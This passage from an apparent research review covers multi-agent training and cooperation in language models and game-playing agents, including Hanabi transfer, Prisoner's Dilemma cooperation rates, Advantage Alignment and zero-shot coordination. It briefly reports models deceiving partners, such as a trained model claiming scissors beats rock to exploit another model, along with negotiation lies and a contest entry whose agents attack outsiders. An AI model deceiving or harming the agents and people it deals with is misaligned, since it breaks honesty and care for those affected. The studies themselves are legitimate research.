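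The agent trained on both competitive games did worse than the untrained model, which is hard to reconcile with this. Yuan and colleagues say that it naturally failed to acquire cooperative skills, but by that reasoning the agents trained on only one competitive game should have failed too. Mixing the two games may have done some harm. Scores may also vary a great deal between training runs. The paper gives a single figure for each set-up, so we can't tell how much repeating the training would change the results.

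Other results in the paper suggest that the amount of transfer depends heavily on the learning method. The agent trained on noughts and crosses scored 34.8 and 44.1 on Mini Hanabi, instead of 50.5, when the researchers made two different changes to the rule that decides how much credit each turn gets for the final result. All of these scores are above the untrained model's 30.0, which is some evidence of transfer.

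### Playing better or answering properly?

An agent can score higher at Hanabi without getting better at cooperating. In Yuan and colleagues' version, a single badly formatted answer ends the game and the pair loses all its points. Training on any of the games discouraged such answers with a penalty of 10, while the maximum reward for playing well was about 4. An agent that learned to format its answers correctly in noughts and crosses would therefore also lose fewer games of Hanabi.

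The most extreme example is an agent that trained on poker against a fixed expert instead of a copy of itself. It scored 0 at both versions of Hanabi and lost every game of noughts and crosses, but still got 86% on a mathematics test. It had probably stopped giving usable answers in any game except poker.

The agent trained on noughts and crosses also lost 9.6% of its Mini Hanabi games by giving answers that were too long. When the researchers removed a training penalty for long answers, that share rose to 20.4% and the average score fell from 50.5 to 38.2. If games lost this way count as 0, the average over the remaining games was about 56 with the penalty and 48 without it, so length accounts for only part of the drop.

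Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the untrained model lost games through unusable answers, so we can't separate this effect from better play. If it explained the whole improvement, the untrained model would also have averaged 56 in the games it completed, and would have had to lose about 46% of its games through unusable answers to end up with 30.0. A small model could fail that often, but this would be surprising for one that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from better play.

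The experiment also doesn't test how agents play with new partners, because every Hanabi score comes from an agent playing with a copy of itself. This may matter less for language models, since the mixed teams in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* had no special trouble playing together. However, those models had not trained by self-play, and GPT-3.5's reversed lists show that a language model can develop a private convention within ten rounds. A useful test would be to pair the agent trained on noughts and crosses with the one trained on poker and see whether they still score around 50.

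Cooperative training can carry over too. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* describes a small Qwen3 model that trained on Hanabi moves rated by another language model. Its score rose by 11 percentage points on a different cooperative task, in which a group guesses numbers. The method and the test differ from those of Yuan and colleagues, so we can't tell from this result whether cooperative games are better training than competitive ones.

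### Cooperating on exam questions

Yuan and colleagues also tested their agents in two systems that combine several language models to answer questions. In AutoGen, agents with different roles, such as an assistant and a stand-in for the user, work towards an answer together. In the other system, a multi-agent debate, one side defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a judge decides. These are the average percentages of correct answers on seven sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science:

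| Training games | AutoGen | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 79.14 | 72.45 |
| **Noughts and crosses** | 80.15 | 75.01 |
| **Kuhn poker** | 81.54 | 74.54 |
| **Mini Hanabi** | 81.54 | 73.70 |
| **Noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker** | 80.34 | 75.24 |
| **All three** | 82.15 | 75.96 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive and cooperative games teach distinct skills. In debate, both agents trained on a single competitive game did better than the one trained on Mini Hanabi, a cooperative game, which fits this conclusion. But in AutoGen, where cooperative training should have helped most, the agent trained on poker scored the same as the one trained on Mini Hanabi.

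The researchers also say that training on cooperative games is necessary for good results in cooperative systems. Their main evidence is that in AutoGen, the agent trained on all three games scored 1.81 points higher than the one trained only on the two competitive games. Almost three quarters of this small difference comes from three questions. The agent trained on all three games answered two more AIME questions and one more AMC question correctly. These sets of competition problems have only 30 and 40 questions, but each counts for as much in the average as sets with hundreds. The agent trained only on poker also did well without training on a cooperative game.

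It is also unclear how much cooperation the AutoGen scores measure. When the agents answered questions alone, their average score rose from 60.7 to 63.5 after training on noughts and crosses, to 61.4 after poker and to 62.1 after Mini Hanabi. A model that reasons better on its own should also do better in a group, just as a fast, accurate Capture the Flag player helps any team.

The researchers also sorted the errors from debates on a set of difficult science questions. Failures between agents, such as ignoring what another agent had written, fell by 11.5%, while formatting errors, repeated loops and similar problems fell by about 7%. But they report these results only for the agent trained on all three games, so the improvement could have come from Mini Hanabi.

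### What zero-sum games do teach language models

The best-supported benefit of zero-sum training for language models is better reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple zero-sum negotiation. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight sets of reasoning questions rose from 34.0 to 44.5, although the training included no such questions. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4.

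To see what had carried over, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for patterns of reasoning in the trained model's games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, that model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, probably because fewer mathematics problems call for this. Working through cases should also help in a cooperative game, for instance when a Hanabi player considers which cards it might be holding.

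Liu and colleagues also tested the model on games it had not practised, but those in their main results are all competitive. They leave cooperative games to future work. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model's average win rate over six games, three of them new to it, rose from 18.7% to 59.5%. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without this training. The untrained base model won only 0.2% of its Pig Dice games. Because Pig Dice depends heavily on luck, the model was probably failing to give valid moves. As with Hanabi, some of the apparent gain in skill may have come from learning how to answer.

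Yuan and colleagues partly fill this gap by testing a *SPIRAL*-trained model on Hanabi. It scored 37.4 on Mini Hanabi, compared with 30.0 for the untrained model, but both scored 13.9 on Simple Hanabi. In AutoGen, it scored less than one point higher than the untrained model, about level with the agent trained only on noughts and crosses. Its Hanabi scores, however, were much lower than those of the agents trained on a single competitive game. This difference may have more to do with the learning rule than with the choice of games. When Yuan and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' rule to train an agent on all three of their own games, it also did badly, scoring only 24.9 on Mini Hanabi even though it had practised that game.

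In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) greatly increased the number of games. A language model wrote 26 new ones, and a second model implemented each game again from the written rules so the researchers could check that both versions behaved the same way. The reward code was fixed and made every game zero-sum. The collection, including versions of the original three games, contained 163 variants with different rules or sizes and another 173 that changed only how the game was written out.

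Qwen3-4B-Base first learned from records of a larger model, the teacher, playing these games against itself. This raised its average on 13 sets of reasoning questions from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9, so self-play accounted for only about an eighth of the total gain. The same amount of training on ordinary reasoning problems, with the same teacher, gave 60.8. When the records contained the teacher's moves without its reasoning, the score fell to 28.8, well below the original 45.5. This suggests that the model benefited mainly from the written reasoning, and that the games were a good way to produce it.

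None of the 13 tests involves cooperation. Li and colleagues found that training on more kinds of game improved the results, but we don't know whether it would also improve results on tests with a partner. To help find out, researchers could use the same models to write cooperative games, in which the reward code gives both players the same reward, and compare the two collections.

### Ability and disposition

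All of these tests measure ability rather than disposition, which is what an agent tends to do when it could gain at someone else's expense. In Hanabi, for example, no player gains by betraying its partner, so a low score means that the pair played badly or failed to coordinate.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their competitiveness scores ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38, and their coordination scores from 0.62 to 0.85. But in games such as a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. How well a model competes is therefore little help in predicting whether it will cooperate.

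The models also differed in how they responded to others:

| Model | Cooperates after the other cooperates | Cooperates after the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat, and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when the other player could no longer punish it for defecting. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Someone who watched only the first nine rounds could easily have thought the two were similar partners.

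The 48-fold figure is less precise than it looks, because the lowest rate is so close to zero that a small change in it would greatly change the ratio. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3% of the time, the ratio would have been 24. The two models also faced different opponents. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones such as GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as simple fixed strategies. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy.

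The choice of opponents matters a great deal for a model that copies the other player. Suppose the opponents cooperate 20% of the time. If we ignore the first round, the response rates in the table imply that Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate about

$$0.2 \times 92.8\% + 0.8 \times 4.5\% \approx 22\%$$

of the time. GPT-5 Nano would cooperate about 1.2% of the time, so the ratio would be about 18. The difference in disposition is still large, but the response rates describe it better than the overall averages do.

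The comparison can't show that competitive training makes models less cooperative, because it doesn't sort the models by how much they trained on competitive games, and they also differ in size, data and other training. Affonso suggests that models compete similarly because they learned from similar text, and cooperate differently because each developer shapes their behaviour differently, but says that observational data can't identify the cause. Size may also explain part of the difference. GPT-5.4, a larger model than GPT-5 Nano from the same developer, cooperated 48.4% of the time.

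The tendency to cooperate also changes from one version to the next. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. If both developers made their models more capable over this period, greater capability alone can't explain either trend.

### How competition could change a disposition

There is a plausible way for competition to make agents less cooperative. Suppose a developer runs two agents and keeps whichever scores higher. What counts is then the difference between their scores, which is the same as setting $\lambda = -1$ in Liao and colleagues' formula. In Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The weight changes a player's rewards as follows:

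| Weight $\lambda$ | Both cooperate | Player cooperates, other defects | Player defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **0** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **−1** | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

At $\lambda = 1$, cooperating is the best response whatever the other player does. At $\lambda = 0$, defecting is the best response, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. At $\lambda = -1$, mutual cooperation is worth no more than mutual defection, so even players who could make a binding agreement would have no reason to agree to cooperate. Cooperating becomes the best response to a cooperator only when $3 + 3\lambda$ is at least 5, so $\lambda$ must be at least two thirds.

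Selection by relative score discourages cooperation less in a large group, because harming one rival does not hold back the others, and two agents that cooperate can both move ahead of the rest. This may be one reason such selection doesn't always reduce cooperation. When Vallinder and Hughes kept the better-performing half of a group of language-model agents in each generation, cooperation rose with one model and fell with another.

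The negotiation experiment offers a little evidence about disposition. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 count the messages in which a player misstated its values, proposed an impossible split or went back on an agreement. In the semi-competitive game, where players could gain by lying, the share of such messages fell from 27% to 6% during training. Earlier work on the same game had found that self-play made deception more common. But much of the decline may reflect fewer mistakes. GPT-3.5 often invented items before training, and the share fell by a similar amount in the cooperative game, where players had no reason to lie.

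None of these studies trains a model on zero-sum games and then measures how often it defects. Simpler agents can learn to defect in social dilemmas through trial and error, but there the dilemma itself rewards defecting. To test whether a disposition carries over from one game to another, researchers could train copies of one model on the same negotiation with $\lambda$ set to −1, 0 and 1. They could then have these copies and an untrained one play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against the same opponents, with no further training. If the copy trained at −1 defected more than the untrained copy across several training runs, that would be direct evidence that competition had changed its disposition.

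## Can conflicts of interest inside a group drive learning to cooperate?

In the 2019 manifesto, Leibo and colleagues expected conflicts inside a group, as well as competition, to produce an autocurriculum. If so, social dilemmas could drive agents to learn cooperation as opponents drive them to learn chess. In experiments, however, agents facing social dilemmas have mostly learned to defect, and have usually learned to cooperate only when researchers changed their rewards or the way they learn.

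### Who watches the watchmen?

Suppose ten people who fish the same lake have agreed on a limit. A day of keeping watch prevents overfishing that would have reduced each person's payoff by 0.5, a total loss of 5. Keeping watch reduces the watcher's own payoff by 1. The group gains from having a watch, but each person does better if someone else keeps it. This is usually called the second-order free-rider problem.

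The group could fine anyone who misses a turn, but then someone has to record the turns and collect the fines, and that work also benefits everyone. Leibo and colleagues use the term "no-free-lunch" for this property of social dilemmas, in which resolving one dilemma causes another to appear elsewhere. They suggest that the resulting challenges may grow steadily in scope and complexity.

In the lake example, the sequence ends if record-keeping costs less than 0.5 a day, because the record-keeper's own share of the benefit then covers the cost. Several published models also seem to avoid the higher-order dilemmas, and the manifesto replies to three kinds of these models.

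In some models, punishing others requires a much smaller sacrifice than cooperating. Leibo and colleagues accept that this may be true where violations are easy to spot, as with the use of farmland, but monitoring many other shared resources takes a lot of effort. In other models, many people punish together. They object that these models leave out the effort of organising joint punishment, although real communities devote resources to quite elaborate arrangements for it. Another proposal is to link reputations across activities, so that someone who shirks one duty loses help with another. But this gives people a reason to fake a good reputation, so the group needs a way to check whether reputations are deserved.

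These replies show that each way out of the dilemma has a drawback, but they don't show that the remaining dilemma is as large as the one before. If the drawbacks shrink at each level, the sequence may end after a step or two. Leibo and colleagues list two open questions: whether anyone can formalise the no-free-lunch property, and what experiments could confirm or refute it.

### Why learners drift towards defection

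A dilemma can challenge agents without giving them a way to learn the solution. The table below uses the payoffs from Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0.

| Chance that the other player cooperates | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting | Average reward if both cooperate this often |
|---|---|---|---|
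| **100%** | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| **50%** | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| **10%** | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| **0%** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Defecting earns at least 1 point more in every row, so trial and error moves both learners down the table, even though their average reward falls at each step. An independent learner treats the other player as part of its environment, so it doesn't account for how its own defections teach the other to defect.

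Defecting in a social dilemma brings an immediate reward, as beating the other team's latest tactic does in hide-and-seek. Retaliation could make defection worse than cooperation over a repeated game, but two agents that have just started learning don't retaliate consistently, so one that starts defecting usually goes unpunished.

### Early experiments with apples and wolves

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied games in which cooperating or defecting takes many small actions. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam. Two hits remove a player from the game for a while. Firing earns nothing directly, but a player who removes the other has all the apples to itself. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when removed players stayed out for a long time, and less when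 apples were plentiful.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if they are close together when one of them catches it. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute this to larger networks helping agents learn the harder strategy in each game, which was aiming at a rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, which suggests that patience alone doesn't produce cooperation.

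Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, came closer to a sequence of challenges. Apples grew back faster when there were more apples nearby, and never grew back in an area that agents had picked bare. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably. A group went through three phases:

| Phase | Training episodes | What happened |
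|---|---|---|
| **Naivety** | Up to about 900 | Agents wandered at random, then learned to find apples, which stayed plentiful |
| **Tragedy** | About 900 to 1,500 | Agents picked so fast that the apples died out, and at worst they collected less than half as many as at the start |
| **Maturity** | From about 1,500 | Agents tagged one another with a beam, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level |

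Agents had learned early on to ignore the tagging beam, but the apple shortage they caused gave them a reason to use it. Tagging eased the shortage because each tagged agent sat out for 25 steps, which left fewer agents picking apples at any one time. When the researchers disabled tagging, the agents harvested much less sustainably, so they don't seem to have learned much restraint.

In another version, only one of twelve agents could tag. It took over a territory, kept the rest out and harvested sustainably, collecting more than the others did. It solved the dilemma by turning part of the shared resource into private property.

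Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the rewards instead, giving agents a dislike of inequality. In a simple game with $N$ players, where player $i$ receives $r_i$, the adjusted reward is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the penalty for having less than others, a rough model of envy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for having more, a rough model of guilt. Suppose one of five agents has 10 apples and the others have 2 each. With $\alpha = 5$, the penalty for an envious agent with 2 apples is 10, which leaves it with −8. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for a guilty agent with 10 apples is only 0.4. The researchers got their strongest results with these values, applied to a running total of recent rewards.

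Ordinary learners failed in both of the study's games. In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, groups of five guilty agents succeeded with two of them cleaning consistently. Envy didn't help, because fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, which resembles the game that Perolat and colleagues used, envy worked much better than guilt. A single envious agent could protect the apples by fining agents that took too many. Each fine reduced the punisher's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, so fines used up a huge part of what the group gained from its apples. Guilty agents wasted less but were easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when a large share of the group felt it.

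An envious agent benefits from fining anyone who has more than it does, so building envy into the agents removed the second-order problem, and they did not have to solve it themselves.

### What ordinary training does to language models

Language models might do better than these agents because they start with human norms of cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with the actions renamed A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise it. In another, Split No-Comm, players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and both can see what each item is worth to each player.

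Trust-and-Split adds conversation. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Both players then see the hands and the requests.

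A cooperative player asks for all the coins when they are worth more to it and for none when they are worth less. A greedy player always asks for all ten. If both tell the truth about their hands and get the winning hand equally often, the rules give these average rewards per round:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 50 | 25 |
| **Player is greedy** | 52.5 | 27.5 |

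A player gains only 2.5 points by being greedy, whatever the other does, but if both are greedy, they lose almost half the points they could have had.

Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained by self-play, with each copy rewarded only for its own score, all became greedy in all three games. This result is the clearest evidence so far that ordinary multi-agent training can remove a language model's initial tendency to cooperate. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins, which shows that honest communication isn't enough to produce cooperation when the incentive to take everything remains.

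Another model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to use little reasoning. It learned to exploit the larger model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. A similar experiment with GPT-5 nano, run only once, had the same result.

### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

Piche and colleagues then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent's learning depend partly on how its choices affect the other player. An advantage measures how much better or worse a result was than in comparable games. In ordinary training, a choice with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. If $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the two players' advantages in round $t$, Advantage Alignment replaces the first player's advantage with

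$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

The sum covers earlier rounds and is positive if they went well for the first player. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more weight. The coefficient $\beta$ (unrelated to the measure of guilt above) sets the strength of the added term, so $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training.

Suppose that in round 2 the first player makes a generous request, with an advantage of −0.5 for itself and 2 for the other player. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the choice gets these weights:

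| First player's result in round 1 | Ordinary training | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Good (advantage of 1)** | −0.5 | 1.12 |
| **Bad (advantage of −1)** | −0.5 | −2.12 |

Ordinary training discourages the generous request whether the other player has treated the agent well or badly. Advantage Alignment encourages it after good treatment and, after bad treatment, discourages it even more than ordinary training does, so the agent learns something close to tit-for-tat. The method needs both players' rewards during training, but the finished agent can play without them. In about half of the training games, the agent played against saved earlier versions of itself.

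The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct eight times on each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents generally cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators. Against unconditional defectors they lost the first round and then defected too. These are the average rewards per round in the other two games, with the agent's score first:

| Agent | Other player | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
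|---|---|---|---|
| **Advantage Alignment** | Its own copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| **Cooperator** | Greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| **Greedy player** | Greedy player | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The cooperators in Trust-and-Split were models trained on the sum of both players' rewards. They scored 49.9 when playing copies of themselves, almost the maximum, but greedy players exploited them. The Advantage Alignment agents earned less joint reward but were much harder to exploit.

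They also seem to have exploited cooperators, although this may be partly an effect of averaging across runs. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. If those two agents did as well against cooperators as ordinary greedy players do, the other six averaged about 43 and their partners about 44. The agents from the six successful runs may therefore have exploited cooperators very little.

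In a harder test, the researchers trained new agents to earn as much as they could against fixed Advantage Alignment agents. The new agents learned to cooperate because the fixed agents retaliated against greed. Saved opponents alone did not produce this behaviour, as every run became greedy when the researchers kept them but set $\beta$ to 0.

The method is still fragile. When the researchers applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The games also have only two players, so an agent always knows whom to punish. In a larger group, such as a village of fishers, someone who retaliates by overfishing also harms everyone who kept to the limit. The researchers did not pair Advantage Alignment agents from different runs, so the agents' scores when playing copies of themselves could depend on private conventions.

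### When helping is costly and nobody sees it

Trust-and-Split reveals every hand and request, so players can detect cheating without effort. The manifesto's higher-order dilemmas, by contrast, arise because monitoring takes effort and others may not notice if a monitor shirks. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested a similar situation, in which a model can either earn a reward by doing its own task or give up that reward and take a loss to uncover a hidden danger in another agent's task.

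In one experiment, scripted partners ensured that the team succeeded if the model checked for the danger and failed if it didn't. Malenfant varied the cost of checking, $k$, and the model's share of the team's reward, $\alpha$. Checking always benefited the team, but it paid off for the model itself only if

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k$$

With a cost of 0.1, for example, the model needed more than 45% of the team's reward to gain from checking. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below this threshold and always did when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46.3% of the cases where doing so lowered its own reward, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9%, even though both models, like GPT-5.6 Sol, understood the payoffs perfectly.

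Whether monitoring creates a second-order dilemma depends partly on the agents. An agent willing to monitor without pay needs no further institution to make it monitor. But this willingness may be unreliable. In the full game, without scripted partners, Fable 5 checked 55.6% of the time when checking was free and 5.6% when it cost 0.15.

### Giving agents a stake in their relatives' success

Another way to weaken a dilemma is to make agents value one another's rewards. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* borrows from biology the idea that helping relatives can spread an organism's own genes. Each agent has a list of genes, and its reward is

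$$r_i^* = \sum_j h_{ij}\, r_j$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the fraction of genes that agents $i$ and $j$ have in common, and $h_{ii} = 1$. Agents with genes 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 0 share three quarters of them, so each counts the other's reward at 75% of its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating would then be the best response whatever the other did.

In a simpler version of the dilemma, a player who cooperates loses $c$ and the other player gains $b$. Cooperating is worthwhile when $hb > c$, where $h$ is the fraction of genes the two players share. This is Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology. If $c = 1$ and $b = 2$, for instance, agents should help those who share more than half of their genes.

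The researchers tested this with 64 agents, one for each possible list of six two-valued genes. The agents could tell one another apart but could not see anyone's genes. They learned to cooperate with the partners Hamilton's rule predicts, while agents with ordinary rewards always defected. In a second experiment, each agent had to treat everyone the same way, and cooperation was more common when agents mostly met relatives.

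This shows that simple learners can find out whom to help from rewards alone. But the new reward removes the dilemma between close relatives, so the result doesn't show that a conflict of interest can teach cooperation. Each agent also chose between only two actions and considered only its immediate reward, so it had nothing more to learn once it knew how to treat each partner.

The paper predicts that an autocurriculum would emerge in future experiments with a larger world, where agents reproduce, mutate and compete for food. As food ran short, agents would have to choose between close and distant relatives. An agent related to two hostile groups might mediate between them or help one destroy the other.

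### How well do agents cooperate with strangers?

A group that has solved its own dilemma may still treat outsiders badly. Researchers designed Melting Pot, a collection of games and test scenarios, to reveal this. Each scenario combines a game with a fixed set of co-players. Agents can train on the game for any length of time, but not with those co-players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the original version, which had about 85 scenarios. In most of the scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the players' interests partly conflict.

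A 2023 contest used four of the games, including Cleanup and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, entrants could practise on 22 scenarios, and the organisers kept another 51 for the final test. An entry's score was the average reward of its own agents and did not include the rewards of the unfamiliar agents they played with.

*Beyond the high score* (2025), a later analysis, found that the top-ranked entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that did not require prosocial abilities. Some lower-scoring entries seemed better at cooperating. The winner reportedly used hard-coded rules for each game instead of a learned policy.

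The contest appendix describes a hard-coded entry from a team called Marlshmallows. In Cleanup, its agents line up along a wall, and the two nearest the river become cleaners. A cleaner leaves to eat apples once it sees enough other players in the river. In a game about claiming territory, the agents fire a beam to recognise one another, then attack players who don't give the signal. These agents coordinate well as a group, but some of that coordination harms players outside it.

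The contest did not directly reward entrants for leaving strangers better off, so the results reflect the scoring more than the limits of learning. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a later contest with a more suitable aim, which is to test whether language-model agents can find and use opportunities for mutual gain with a variety of partners.

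### Is there a cooperative counterpart to hide-and-seek?

None of these experiments produced a long sequence of increasingly difficult cooperative challenges like the six stages of hide-and-seek. The study by Perolat and colleagues comes closest, but it contains only one crisis and one response, which was to remove rivals. Advantage Alignment produced tit-for-tat, which is impressive, but the researchers did not observe a new dilemma arising from it.

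One reason may be that the games leave little room for higher levels. Agents can tag or fine one another, but they cannot appoint a watchman, keep a record of who failed to punish, or change the rules. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* proposes making its tests harder over time by using newer agents as co-players. This could produce a series of increasingly difficult challenges, but researchers would be adding each one themselves.

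A direct test would let agents give up some reward to monitor a shared resource, see who had skipped monitoring, and give up more to punish them. If the no-free-lunch argument is right, each time the group controls free riding at one level, it should reappear at the next, for example moving from monitoring to punishing. Varying how much reward agents give up to monitor would show how many levels appear before some agent finds it worthwhile to do the remaining work without being asked.

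## Which training methods produce agents that cooperate with new partners?

Most methods for preparing agents to meet new partners use games in which all players share a reward, rather than social dilemmas. Researchers have tried to stop agents from depending on the habits of copies of themselves by scrambling the conventions they rely on, training them with many different partners, and moving them between many environments.

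### Other-play and the odd lever

Hu and colleagues explain their method, other-play, with a second version of the lever game. Two strangers again score only if they pull the same lever out of ten, but now nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine, because it can match every time and earn 1. Strangers who each pick one of the nine match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, which each can pick out because it is the only one with a different payoff.

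Other-play finds this solution by training the agent with a copy of itself that sees the game under different labels. If the agent gets into the habit of pulling lever 4, its copy pulls any of the nine equal levers at random, so the habit stops paying. No relabelling can swap the tenth lever with another, because its payoff is different. In symbols, the method looks for the policies that maximise

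$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

where $J$ is the pair's average score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random from $\Phi$, the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, $\Phi$ contains the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. An agent can't use "blue" as a code for "discard your first card" if its partner may see the same card as red.

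Other-play greatly improved cross-play in Hanabi, and it also improved play with people. In a test with 20 board-game players, two people played each deck separately, one paired with the other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The other-play team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on 3.

The designer has to know the game's symmetries in advance, and some private codes still work after the relabelling. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", so swapping the colours doesn't affect the code.

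### Watching where the partner looks

Other-play also can't help when all the options are equally good and none is the odd one out. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed a card game to show this. Two players must pick the same card out of five, and each sees the colours and positions in a different random order. They have seven steps to deliberate before they choose in private. Other-play agents matched only at chance level, one time in five, even with their training partners.

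Two people could solve this by looking at a card and noticing where the other was looking. MATE, the researchers' extension of other-play, gives agents a similar ability. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight the network gives to each part of the picture. The agent receives its partner's latest map, translated into its own arrangement of the cards. An extra training objective encourages the agent to attend to the objects its partner is about to attend to.

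MATE agents matched in 87% of games with their own partners and 82% with partners from other runs. Matching with partners from other runs fell to chance when the researchers removed the relabelling, the partner's map or the extra objective. In an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook can see the recipe, MATE scored an average of 132 with new partners. Other-play averaged 117, and Forkel and colleagues' self-play with extra randomness averaged 125. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

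MATE agents have an advantage in the card game because they receive information that the others lack. They also need access to their partners' attention maps, which human players don't provide. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with other programs.

### Partners at every level of skill

A designer can also let the agent practise with partners who have many different private habits, instead of removing those habits. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call their version of this method "fictitious co-play". They trained 32 agents by self-play in Overcooked and saved each one at three points: before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

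In a test with 114 people, the players served more soups with an agent trained by fictitious co-play than with agents trained by self-play, by population training or with a model of human play. They also preferred it to the other three. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' human model, fictitious co-play needed no recordings of people playing.

The less skilled partners turned out to be essential. When the researchers trained the agent only with the finished versions, it served far fewer soups per game:

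| Test partner | Trained with all versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation of human play** | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| **Self-play agents from other runs** | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| **Untrained agents** | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The agent trained only with experts did worse even with skilled partners, so it lacked more than practice at helping beginners. An untrained cook is a more useful training partner than the untrained humanoids in Bansal and colleagues' sumo experiment, perhaps because the agent still has to make soup and get around a partner standing in the wrong place. Removing the weaker versions also cut the number of partners from 96 to 32, so the table doesn't show that weak partners teach better than strong ones.

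Strouse and colleagues warn that complex games may need an unrealistically large number of partners, and even a large pool may lack variety.

### Partners that are incompatible on purpose

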